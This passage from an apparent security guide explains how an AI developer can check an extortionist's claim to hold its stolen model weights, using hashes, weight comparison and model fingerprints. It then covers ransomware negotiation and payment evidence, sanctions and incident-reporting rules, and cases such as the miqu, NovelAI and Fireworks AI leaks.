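| File hashes | By copying the developer's own list of hashes |
| A few numbers from the weights | Hardly at all, unless the numbers also appear in a public model |
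| A whole file | Not at all, unless the file comes from a public model |

### Why answers prove little

A model's answers quoted in a ransom note don't prove that the sender has its weights, because anyone with an account can get answers from a model. Answers from an unreleased model show that somebody reached it, but a stolen password or a tester's account would have been enough. A claimant can also train a second model on the first one's answers, which is called distillation. The second model picks up the original's style, some of its mistakes and sometimes its name.

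Comparing models' answers statistically doesn't help much either. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of published models with the same design. Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further, differed more from Llama 2 than two separately trained models did.

A claimant can offer better evidence than text by providing the probability the model gives to every possible next word. In nearly all current language models, the last steps scale an internal list of numbers to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere, and then stretch and rotate that sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. Each model has its own ellipse. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) used these ellipses to trace outputs to their source among four open models. Each output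 was always closest to the ellipse of its true source, by several orders of magnitude, and the method also distinguished the final version of one model from the checkpoint before it.

Faking such a list without the weights is expensive. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the queries needed to work out the ellipse of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost over $150,000. For a model with 70 billion weights, they estimated that the queries would cost over $16 million and, by a rough extrapolation, that the computation would take thousands of years.

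But a customer who can buy genuine probabilities can pass them on. In autumn 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that sold them, and only for a few models. If a developer doesn't sell them, a full list of probabilities means the claimant either ran the model or got into the system that runs it. The test also fails on altered copies, because changing the weights can change the ellipse.

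Some claimants may put up a demonstration of the allegedly stolen model that others can try. The developer can send it an unusual sentence and search its own service's logs for that sentence. If the sentence appears, the demonstration is passing questions to the real service. If not, the developer can use a test described in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, 2025). Models memorize the last part of their training data best, so a derived model should assign higher probability to later examples than to earlier ones. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, the probability of seeing such a pattern by chance was about one in 100 million or lower in all but six cases. The method requires the developer's training data in its original order and a demonstration that reveals probabilities.

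### File lists and hashes

A developer can calculate how large its weight files should be from the number of weights and the bytes each one takes. A file list with the exact sizes for an unreleased model therefore probably comes from someone who saw the folder. But a cloud storage account may have permission to list files without permission to read them, so the list doesn't show that this person could copy the weights.

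A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a whole file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file gives a very different string. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash, so a match identifies an exact copy.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the claimant has a copy of the weights. Developers keep lists of hashes to check their own downloads, and a thief may have taken only the list. The company could rule this out by choosing a random phrase and asking the claimant to hash it together with the file, which nobody can do without access to the whole file.

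A hash that doesn't match proves very little, because hashes don't show how similar two files are. The hash changes if the same weights are saved in another format or split into a different number of files. It also changes if the weights are fine-tuned or quantised (rounded so that each takes fewer bytes).

Developers should compute a hash for every checkpoint when they save it. They often delete old checkpoints to free space, and a stored hash lets them recognise an exact copy afterwards.

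### Comparing the numbers

A weights file consists of tensors, which are named grids of numbers. The security team can first compare the tensors' names and shapes with those in the original file, but a match doesn't prove that the weights are the same, because many models share a design. Zhu and colleagues found 21 public models with the same design.

The values themselves are far better evidence. An excerpt of one million two-byte values takes up 2 megabytes, small enough to email, and a much shorter excerpt would be enough. Suppose each value had a one-in-a-hundred chance of matching by luck. The chance of ten in a row matching at a given place would be one in 10²⁰. Even in a model with a trillion places to look, the chance of a false match would be about one in 100 million. This figure is rough because real weights are not fully independent of one another, but luck can't explain a few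 dozen exact matches.

If the thief has rounded or fine-tuned the weights, they will no longer match the originals exactly, but the two sets of values will still rise and fall together. The team can measure this with a correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. For a million unrelated pairs of values, the correlation would rarely be more than 0.003 from zero. A rounded copy should have a correlation close to 1.

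The excerpt should come from the middle of the model, because someone without the weights can sometimes work out the last layer from the model's outputs. Finlayson and colleagues did this almost exactly for a tiny model of one million weights. Their cost estimates suggest that nobody could do it in full with a large model, but an excerpt from the middle avoids relying on those estimates.

Some older weight formats can run hidden code when a program loads them, so the rule about isolated machines applies to these files too.

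### Fingerprints for altered copies

Direct comparison becomes harder if someone has trained the stolen model for a long time, removed parts of it or rearranged it. For such cases, researchers have developed model fingerprints, which are features of the weights that persist through later changes.

The test by Zhu and colleagues determines whether two models started from the same random numbers. Every training run begins with random weights, and training never quite erases them. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit has its own row of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, so in two separately trained models, the first unit of one has no reason to resemble the first unit of the other. The test works in three steps:

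1. Pair each row in a layer of one model with a row in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
2. Measure how far the pairs keep the original order. In a derived model, the first row pairs with the first and the second with the second, while in unrelated models the order is random.
3. Calculate how likely such an orderly result would be by chance, and combine the answers from all the layers.

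The 21 models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related, and the test identified all 69. For the related pairs with Llama 2 that the researchers list, the probability of a chance result was too small for a computer's usual number format to represent. One of those relatives, Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The test also correctly identified as unrelated two models that the researchers trained on the same data, starting from different random numbers.

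A distilled model also counts as unrelated, since its training started from its own random weights. That is the correct result for a company checking an extortion claim, because whoever made the imitation doesn't have the stolen weights.

Shuffling the hidden units defeats this first test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which compares two sets of weights that a thief would have to shuffle in the same way. It still recognised a relative of Llama 2 after they retrained any one of its 32 main processing blocks from scratch. But an extortionist has little reason to disguise the weights, since the claim is worth more if the company can confirm it.

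*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether fingerprints survive longer training. The method first undoes any reordering of the weights by matching the tables that turn words into numbers. It then compares the weights that control attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to each other. In tests on 60 related pairs of models and 90 unrelated pairs, no unrelated pair scored above 1.5 out of 100, while fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored above 96. A programming model trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens was still 135 standard deviations from the unrelated pairs. The hardest case, a small model cut out of a larger one, was 12 standard deviations away. The comparison takes under 30 seconds on one graphics card.

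The 90 unrelated pairs came from only 20 models, which is a small sample for ruling out false alarms. The wide gap between the groups is more reassuring than the perfect score. An older fingerprint called REEF scored some unrelated pairs above 95 out of 100, so a company that relied on it could easily confirm a false claim.

These methods need whole tensors. A single 8,192 by 8,192 tensor of two-byte values takes up 134 megabytes, so a 2-megabyte excerpt is too small for a fingerprint, though it is enough for direct comparison. Other methods require running the model. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how attention shifts between nearly identical prompts, using 60 pairs, and reported similarities above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated families.

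Fingerprints can mislead a company that has published some of its models. A fraudster could download an open model, fine-tune it a little and present it as the company's secret one. If the secret model was trained from the open one, the fingerprint would match. A fingerprint that survives more training is worse at telling related models apart. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, found that their signature forms mostly during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and hardly changes afterwards. Llama 3.1 and a further-trained version of it had almost identical signatures.

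The team should subtract the public model's weights from both the sample and the secret model, and check whether the differences match. A fraudster who has only the public model can't reproduce the company's private changes.

### Dating the theft

A training run saves checkpoints at known times, so matching the stolen weights to a checkpoint gives the earliest possible date for the theft, as the newest commit does for stolen code. If the weights match a checkpoint saved at 06:00 on 3 March, nobody can have copied them before then.

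The latest date is harder to establish, because a thief may take an old checkpoint long after the developer has made newer ones. If the developer deleted that checkpoint on 17 March and no other copies existed, the theft happened in the two weeks before that, and investigators can concentrate on the logs from that period. If a contractor or a backup system also had the checkpoint, the theft could have happened later.

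If the copy is exact, its hash will match that of one checkpoint. If it has been altered, the team has to compare its weights with those of each checkpoint to find the closest. Late checkpoints often differ very little, so a heavily rounded copy may fit several about equally well. The team should then use the date of the earliest of them as the start of the period when the theft could have happened.

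Training checkpoints often include extra numbers that are needed to resume an interrupted run but not to use the model. If the claimant's sample includes them, the files probably came from training storage rather than from the machines that serve customers.

### How long the copying takes

A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it at 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. A stolen model could realistically be that large, since Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

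| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| One million values, two bytes each | 2 MB | 0.016 seconds |
| 70 billion weights, two bytes each | 140 GB | 19 minutes |
| One trillion weights, one byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours |
| 2.8 trillion weights, half a byte each | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours |
| 2.8 trillion weights, one byte each | 2.8 TB | 6.2 hours |

These times assume that the connection runs at full speed throughout, but a patient thief needs far less bandwidth. Lapsus$ had eight days to copy the terabyte it claimed to have taken from Nvidia. Copying a terabyte evenly over eight days takes less than 12 megabits per second, about as much as two or three high-definition video streams. A thief could copy a trillion-weight model at the same pace.

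An archive that is too small to hold the model shows that the claim is false, but a plausible size doesn't confirm it, because anyone can calculate the expected size by multiplying the number of parameters by the bytes used to store each one.

### The miqu leak

In January 2024, outsiders had to identify a model without having the original. VentureBeat reported that on or about 28 January, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The press coverage mentions no demand for money.

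People soon suspected that the model came from Mistral AI. Its page gave the same prompt format (the markers that separate a user's message from the answer) as Mistral's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". The model also equalled or beat Mistral's best open model in most of the tests that users ran, and outperformed the strongest version of Mistral Medium in some, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

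The guess was right, but the evidence was weak. Anyone can train a model to use Mistral's prompt format, and a model distilled from Mistral's answers might have scored about as well. Some users thought Mistral itself had leaked the model, since it often released models unannounced.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, answered on X on 31 January (TechBriefly, 2024). He wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers. The leaker worked for a company with legitimate access, so nobody had to hack Mistral.

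Mensch also said the model's pretraining finished on the day Mistral released Mistral 7B, in late September 2023. The employee must have copied the files between then and 28 January, about four months later. Mistral's record of when it gave the customer the model would narrow that period. Mensch did not say whether Mistral knew of the leak before the post appeared, so it is not known whether the post was the first sign of the leak.

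He also did not say whether Mistral had identified the customer through the watermark, a hidden mark in the model. A developer could trace a leak this way by putting a different mark in each customer's copy, but it has to do so before handing over the files. Zeng and colleagues warn that watermarks can make a model perform worse and may not survive heavy further training.

A year later, Zhu and colleagues compared miqu's weights with those of Llama 2. The match was as strong as for any known relative, even though the leaked files had been quantised, and two unrelated models of the same size showed no match. This supports Mensch's statement that the model came from Llama 2. It doesn't show that Mistral did the retraining, because many other developers have built on Llama 2. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) assumes, as is usual in this research, that the checker has full access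 to the original model. Only Mistral had that access in miqu's case, so the evidence that the model was Mistral's is still mainly Mensch's word. He had some reason to welcome the attention, and used the same post to say that Mistral had made good progress since. But admitting that a customer had leaked a model was also embarrassing, and I see no good reason to doubt him.

### After a match

Proof that someone holds the weights doesn't show how many other copies exist, because a buyer can produce the same evidence as the thief. By the time Mensch commented on miqu, another user had already made an unquantised version, and nobody could have counted the downloads on private machines.

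If the first sample isn't enough to check the claim, the company may want to ask for more, but any reply opens a negotiation. The claimant learns that someone is reading the messages and finds the claim plausible. A request for a particular tensor may also reveal which model the company is most worried about. The team should first get everything it can from the sample and the company's logs, and leave the decision about contact to whoever would handle a negotiation.

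If the company decides to ask the claimant for evidence, one request that settles the question is better than a series of small ones. It could ask for a 2-megabyte excerpt from a named middle layer, or for a hash of the file combined with a random phrase. The company should not send any of its own hashes or weights for comparison, because the claimant could show them to buyers as proof that the files are genuine.

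## Answering the demand: payment, refusal and reporting

A company that pays an extortionist usually gets either a key that unlocks encrypted files or a promise to delete copied files and keep quiet about them. The company can test the key, but it can't verify the deletion because the attacker may have another copy on a machine the company doesn't know about. A video of someone erasing the files shows at most that they were erased from one disk.

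When thieves only copy source code or weights, there is nothing to unlock, so payment buys only the promise.

| What the attacker offers | Can the victim check it before paying? | Can the victim check it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| A key to encrypted files | Yes, on a few test files | Yes, by using it |
| A list of the stolen files | Partly, against its own records | Partly, against its own records |
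| A delay before publication | No | Yes, until the new date |
| Deletion of every copy | No | No |
| A sale to the victim alone | No | No |

### How often the keys work

Attackers often let a victim test decryption before paying. In the leaked LockBit chats that Castaño and colleagues studied, affiliates offered to unlock a few files, in an archive of up to 10 megabytes, as a free test.

*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures on what happens after victims pay. It covers 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023, drawn from police files and the records of one incident-response firm. Of the 119 victims that paid, three never got a decryption key and eight got one that was late or only partly worked. Attackers demanded more money from at least nine. One of these had paid €10,000 when the attacker asked for about €1.3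 million more, claiming that the price was €10,000 per server.

Compass Security's *LockBit Breach* (2025), a separate count of the leaked chats, found that every victim that paid received the decryption tool, although LockBit's managers had to step in twice. Castaño and colleagues found victims complaining that their files stayed locked, but both findings can be right because a victim may receive a tool that doesn't work.

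### What happened to the data after payment

In February 2024, British police and their partners took over LockBit's servers and found data belonging to victims who had paid, according to the National Crime Agency's *NCA leads international investigation targeting world's most harmful ransomware group*. By May, investigators had established that the gang did not routinely delete stolen data after payment. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* also describes numerous attacks in which victims paid for decryption keys that did not work.

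Before the seizure, many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because the gang had a business reason to keep its word and seemed unlikely to publish the data of victims that paid. They may have been right about publication, but Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, its review of the second quarter of 2026, points out that nobody outside the gang could see whether it had deleted anything. Coveware sells negotiation services to victims and belongs to Veeam, which makes backup software. Advice against paying may lose Coveware some negotiating work, but it also suits Veeam, whose products make paying less necessary. The police finding doesn't depend on Coveware's judgment.

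Coveware also describes a June 2026 case in which a new group called Icarus stole sales records belonging to customers of the software company Klue. Somebody reportedly paid to have the data deleted. It then emerged that a separate criminal group had kept the victims' names and samples of the data, which left the victims open to more extortion. Coveware calls the payment "purported", so the case is weaker evidence than the files on LockBit's servers.

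Even an extortionist who means to keep a promise may not control every copy. In one LockBit chat, a victim of RansomHub, another gang, learned that it now had to negotiate with LockBit because the affiliate holding its data had switched gangs and taken the data along.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the police files studied by Meurs and colleagues, in which none of the 119 victims that paid faced a repeat demand over undeleted data. If attackers had copied data from all 119, a true rate of up to about 2.5% could have produced no such cases by chance. If they had copied data from only 40, the rate could be as high as 7.5%. The files also end in early 2023 and wouldn't include resales that victims never learned about. They are good evidence that few attackers soon demanded more money over the data, but weak evidence that attackers deleted it.

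Victims increasingly refuse to pay for deletion. In the data-theft extortion cases that Coveware handled, the share of victims who paid fell to 15% in the second quarter of 2026, from about 25% two quarters earlier. Coveware doesn't say how many cases there were, and the figure excludes victims who ignored the demand and contacted nobody.

The CL0P gang's mass thefts show the same decline over a longer period. Coveware estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first campaign, in 2021, close to 20% in the second, in early 2023, and about 2.5% in the third, later that year. It recorded no payments in the fourth, in 2024. The data stolen in the fourth campaign was not very sensitive, which may explain part of the decline. But victims of the Oracle campaign in 2025 also rarely responded, although their data was sensitive.

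### How LockBit bargained

The leaked LockBit database contains 208 negotiation chats from December 2024 to April 2025. In many, the victim never wrote anything. Castaño and colleagues analysed the attackers' side of 51 chats and found that affiliates followed a routine of introducing themselves, stating a demand, offering the free test, threatening to destroy or share the data, and haggling over the price.

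According to Compass Security, opening demands ranged from $2,000 to $2 million, and some victims got discounts of up to 80%. Victims made contact in 97 chats, and 16 of them paid. Information Age's *Don't go to the police or the FBI for help* examined 12 of the chats and found discounts of between 5% and 70%. One victim negotiated an €80,000 demand down by 37.5% in four days. Some affiliates took about 20% off for payment in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace than Bitcoin.

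Most payments seem to have been small. Nineteen Bitcoin addresses that affiliates gave out in the chats received a total of 6.77 bitcoin, an average of roughly $30,000 per address at the time. A large company is likely to face a much larger opening demand. LockBit asked Royal Mail for £65 million in 2023.

Affiliates searched the stolen files for evidence of what a victim could afford. They pointed several victims to the victims' own insurance contracts, and when one victim claimed financial hardship, they showed it its own bank statement. Before a company says it can't pay, it should check whether the thieves copied its financial records.

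Attackers enforced some payment deadlines. Cisco Talos' *XOXO to Prague* found several cases in which the demand rose after a set date, and notes that the Easter bank holidays made it harder for European victims to pay in time. But Meurs and colleagues report that negotiators rarely see attackers carry out the familiar threat to double the price after 48 hours. Royal Mail's negotiator kept LockBit talking for weeks without ever making a counteroffer. LockBit offered a 12.5% discount on 1 February, and two days later the negotiator asked it to wait for the board.

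Longer negotiations go with larger discounts. Meurs and colleagues also collected 237 transcripts from 23 gangs. In chats of ten messages or fewer, no attacker gave a discount and no victim paid. In chats of more than 100 messages, 86% of victims got a discount, typically about two-thirds off, and almost half paid. This doesn't prove that talking lowers the price, because a victim that intends to pay has more reason to keep talking. In an older set of 45 of these transcripts, LockBit also gave smaller discounts than most, averaging under 8%, and only three of those victims paid. The Gentlemen, a gang whose records leaked in May 2026, opened one negotiation at $250,000 and received $190,000, according to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke The Gentlemen*.

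Anyone who writes to an extortionist should assume the public will read the messages. Castaño and colleagues saw signs that outside researchers had repeatedly logged in to many of the chats while the chats were still open. LockBit itself published its whole exchange with Royal Mail, according to ITPro's *LockBit releases entire negotiation history with Royal Mail*. In the leaked database, Cisco Talos found messages that no company would want a regulator to read, in which victims asked for more time so that they could gather the money in small amounts and avoid money-laundering checks.

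### Auctions and staged leaks

Attackers who steal technology can also increase the pressure publicly by selling the files to others or releasing them in stages. In April 2021, the REvil gang demanded $50 million from Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese manufacturer that builds MacBooks for Apple. REvil said Quanta had refused to pay. On 20 April, the day of an Apple product launch, the gang published drawings of unreleased MacBooks, invited Apple to buy the files back by 1 May, and threatened to leak more every day until somebody paid. Quanta confirmed an attack on a small number of its servers but did not say when or how it had discovered it.

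By the end of the month, REvil had removed the Apple drawings from its leak site without explanation. Neither company announced a payment. In October, Apple released MacBooks with the ports that the drawings had already revealed.

CD Projekt, the Polish developer of Cyberpunk 2077 and The Witcher 3, discovered an attack on 8 February 2021. The attackers had encrypted some of its machines and left a note in which they claimed to have copied the source code of its main games and gave the company 48 hours to get in touch. The company published the note the next day, said it would not negotiate, and restored its systems from backups. Its statement doesn't make clear whether staff noticed the encrypted machines before they read the note.

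Within days, sellers were auctioning the code on a criminal forum, with bids starting at $1 million and an immediate-sale price of $7 million. They soon closed the auction, saying they had accepted an outside offer on condition that they sold to nobody else. Nobody confirmed that a buyer existed, and the sellers may have claimed a sale to hide the lack of one. In June, CD Projekt said it had reason to believe that stolen internal data was circulating online, so any exclusivity a buyer paid for lasted about four months.

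An auction also puts the victim in a poor position as a bidder. TeamPCP invited Mistral AI to buy its own code for $25,000, but could have kept a copy after the sale. A rival bidder who received a working copy would still get what it paid for, but the victim would not, because it is paying to ensure that nobody else has the code.

The Grand Theft Auto VI leaks began on Wednesday 19 August 2026, a week before a planned preview on Netflix. Someone using the name CyberLeek posted two clips of the unreleased game and an alleged map, then part of an unreleased scene the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Grand Theft Auto 6 Leak Prompts Cyberleek Warning*. Like Lapsus$ at Nvidia, CyberLeek demanded a change to the product, asking Rockstar Games and its parent, Take-Two, to sell the game on physical discs. The Los Angeles Times' *What to know about the big 'Grand Theft Auto' leaks* (2026) lists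 two further demands, full offline access and no extra charges for single-player content.

*The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* (Kapko, 2026) reports that CyberLeek made money from its audience by launching a cryptocurrency token and marking the stolen clips with a link to buy it. CyberLeek also offered to sell advertising on future leaks. A thief who can earn money this way doesn't need the victim to pay and has little reason to stop leaking if the victim does.

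Take-Two went to court to identify the leaker. Judges granted its requests for subpoenas against Discord, Microsoft and X, and CyberLeek's websites were offline by 24 August, but they later came back online. In October, after releasing 24 minutes of footage, CyberLeek threatened to publish a full build of the game's story once the token reached a total value of $30 million, unless Take-Two agreed to sell discs and apologise. Lilly (2026), in *GTA 6 Leaker Guns For Take-Two With Disc And Apology Ultimatum*, reported that the token's value rose from about $3.8 million to $5.5 million after the threat.

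After the game went on sale in November, CyberLeek claimed to have released an Xbox development build without the main program file needed to play it. A countdown was running for that file too, according to VGC's *Cyberleek claims to release development build of GTA 6*. Take-Two has not said when it learned of the theft. A security researcher told Kapko that Take-Two's response resembled an insider investigation. An employee with legitimate access to the build could have taken a copy without breaking in.

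| Case | Theft or intrusion | Company knew | Attacker spoke | Demand or listing as first sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta, Apple's designs | No date given | No date given | By 20 April 2021 | Not known |
| CD Projekt, source code | No date given | 8 February 2021 | By 8 February 2021 | Not known |
| Take-Two, Grand Theft Auto VI | No date given | No date given | By 19 August 2026 | Not known |

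Refusing did not keep the files private in any of these cases. The cost of the leaks is less clear. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that even a playable leak was unlikely to hurt the game's sales much, though Take-Two's share price fell in August.

### Reasons to pay

One good reason for some victims to consider paying, even for a promise they can't check, is to gain time. Apple's drawings and Rockstar's story would lose most of their value as secrets on a known date, so a delay of a few weeks could matter a lot. A company with exposed keys may also want time to replace them before strangers read the code. But Royal Mail gained time just by talking, and replacing keys takes days at most if staff start at once. Talking also carries a risk. Coveware warns that extortionists increasingly harass the people who engage with them, and have made false emergency calls that sent armed police to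 executives' homes.

A victim that doesn't know what the thieves took may hope to find out by paying. It can usually ask for a file list first, but the answer may be unreliable. In one transcript that Meurs and colleagues quote, a negotiator for the Akira gang first said that the gang was preparing a list of the stolen data, then said a few messages later that it hadn't taken any.

The most serious reason to pay is to limit harm to other people. The average payment in Coveware's cases rose to $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026, while the median was $150,000. Coveware attributes the gap mainly to a few large payments over stolen data, many of them by law firms whose clients' secrets were at risk. If payment keeps those files off a public site, fewer people will read them, even if the thief keeps a copy. The record of gangs such as LockBit suggests that payment sometimes achieves this.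 But the company still has to warn the clients, because it can't tell them that the data is gone.

A company can roughly estimate the most that payment is worth by multiplying the loss publication would cause by how much payment lowers the chance of publication. For illustration, if publication would cost $5 million and payment would lower its chance from 80% to 30%, payment is worth at most $2.5 million. Companies often set this limit too high by counting costs they will bear anyway, such as legal notices and lawsuits, or harm from a private sale, which payment may not prevent.

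For ordinary source code, the result will usually be low. The company can replace the keys, fix the flaws the code reveals and warn the customers named in it. These steps reduce the harm from publication without relying on a criminal to keep a promise.

### Why weights are different

A company can't make stolen weights useless by replacing them, as it can with a stolen key. Even if it trains a new model, anyone with the files can still run the old one. A single copy is enough to do this, so an extortionist who deletes nine copies out of ten has given the company almost nothing.

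Suppose four people hold the weights: the intruder, the gang's administrator, a partner who was meant to sell them, and one early buyer. If each has a 90% chance of deleting the files, and they decide independently, the chance that all four do is about 66%. That leaves about a one-in-three chance that a complete, working copy survives. Real criminals are probably much less likely than this to delete their copies.

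There is still some case for paying, especially if the model could help someone carry out a serious attack. Thousands of people can download weights from a public site, while a thief who keeps them private may be the only one using them. But the company would be relying on the thief to keep the weights private for as long as the model remained dangerous or valuable, and the thief could repeat the threat every few months to demand another payment.

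Without the thief's cooperation, the company can look for public copies and ask hosting sites to remove them, warn the authorities about what the model can do, and revoke any credentials stored with the files. These steps don't recover the weights, but together they deal with the risks that the ransom is supposed to reduce.

### Limits on whom a victim may pay

Paying may be illegal. US sanctions law forbids payments to listed people and groups, and the restrictions also apply to insurers, negotiators and others who help make the payment. In its 2021 advisory on ransomware, the US Treasury warns that it can penalise victims even if they didn't know whom they were paying. It treats a prompt and full report to law enforcement as a significant reason for leniency.

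In May 2024, Britain, the US and Australia sanctioned LockBit's leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, so paying a LockBit ransom can breach sanctions, even if the victim deals only with an affiliate. Castaño and colleagues traced the payments and found that 19% to 20% usually went to addresses run by LockBit itself.

Because the name on a demand is unreliable, a company should have a sanctions lawyer and the police look at the attacker's payment address and methods before it agrees on a sum. If they can't identify the recipient, the company still risks violating sanctions by paying.

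### Whom the company has to tell

Paying does not remove a duty to report. As of December 2026, four sets of rules matter most to an AI developer, and they treat stolen weights very differently.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Does theft of weights count without further harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule, Form 8-K Item 1.05 | An incident that the company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgment | Yes, if it is material |
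| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | Five days after the company becomes aware | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, somebody has to die or be injured |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after the company determines that one occurred | No, under the 2026 amendments |

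The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 disclosure rule applies only to companies that file reports with the Commission. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide this without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, so it can't postpone the disclosure deadline by delaying the decision. Incidents include unauthorised access that endangers confidential information, including weights and source code, even on a rented server. The Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety. In June 2024, the Commission's staff clarified that a company that has paid a ransom and ended the attack must still decide whether the incident was material.

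The EU code is voluntary, and its security chapter covers the most capable models, which the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signatories send an initial report to the European Commission's AI Office, then updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. The code explicitly lists exfiltration of weights as a reportable incident. The AI Act requires all developers of such models, including non-signatories, to report serious incidents without undue delay. But it defines a serious incident by consequences such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that a theft alone doesn't count.

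SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts unauthorised access to model weights, or their exfiltration, as a critical safety incident only if death or bodily injury results. A developer whose stolen weights are for sale on a criminal forum therefore has no duty under this clause to tell California's Office of Emergency Services until someone has been injured or killed.

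New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule in the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which covered theft of weights that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments largely replaced that wording with California's but kept a much shorter deadline. A developer relying on an older summary of the act can therefore misjudge what it has to report.

A privately owned US developer that has not signed the EU code could have its weights stolen and have no clear duty to report the theft under any of the four. It may still have duties to customers under its contracts, or under data-protection law if the thieves also took personal data.

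Each of the four deadlines runs from when the company discovered the incident, became aware of it or reached a decision about it, not from the theft or the demand. An unchecked extortion message may not amount to awareness, but one with an excerpt that matches the company's weights almost certainly does. If a signatory to the EU code confirms such a match on a Friday evening, it has until Wednesday to report, even if it is still deciding whether to answer the extortionist.

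## Whether the theft of model weights would announce itself

Attackers were the first to tell the victim in at most 35% of the data thefts that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Too few thefts of model weights are publicly known to calculate a similar figure for them. In the few known cases, no extortion demand is known to have come first, and either the files appeared online for anyone to download or a company that held them found the intruder itself.

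### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service that generates stories and pictures with AI. In October 2022, its stolen source code and the weights of its image models spread publicly. Its developer, Anlatan, was just over a year old at the time.

Anlatan later sent GitHub a takedown notice about repositories that gave people links and other means of getting copies of its software. It wrote that it had caught the same user twice distributing "our model and development code". It also wrote that it had "received information" about the repositories, so somebody else may have reported them to the company.

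The notice concerns copies that were already circulating, so it can't show whether Anlatan discovered the break-in before the files appeared or because they appeared. Either way, no ransom demand is publicly known, and a thief who gives the files away has nothing left to bargain with. The employee who leaked miqu in 2024 also posted the model without asking for anything.

### Fireworks AI, October 2026

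Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. It mostly serves open models that anyone can download, but customers also use it to train their own versions, so it stores weights and training data that belong to other companies.

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Customers had stored keys and tokens in those settings. Fireworks wrote in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, dates that bulletin to 9 October.

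A month later, on 9 November, Fireworks reported that it had also found "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Fireworks had hired Unit 42, the investigation arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, to help find out what the intruder had reached.

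"Incomplete" could mean that the models were checkpoints from unfinished training runs, or that the intruder got only part of each file. This matters because half a file is usually useless. 杨 takes the word in the first sense and writes of unfinished weights. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* omits the word and reports that the weights of certain customers were compromised. "Impact" is also vague, since an intruder can open a file without copying it. Fireworks is therefore probably, but not certainly, a case of stolen weights.

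The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day an intruder used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and run an unauthorised job. Fireworks detected this the same day, according to 杨. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data (*Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, reprinted in Claims Journal, 2026).

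Customers heard about this from Fireworks. Fireworks noticed the misuse on 6 October, an intruder used the stolen credentials to read Uber drivers' records the next day, and Fireworks told Uber on 9 October. Uber's alerts for unauthorised access to the data did not go off because the credentials were genuine. Uber has since told 149,346 people about the theft, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*.

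Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, learned the extent of the breach in stages, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Fireworks first contacted Notion on the evening of 2 November, when Notion's developers believed that the intruder had reached only made-up test data. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might be involved, and the list of affected data was final on 8 November. A customer that kept its own fine-tuned weights at Fireworks would also have depended on Fireworks to learn what the intruder had reached.

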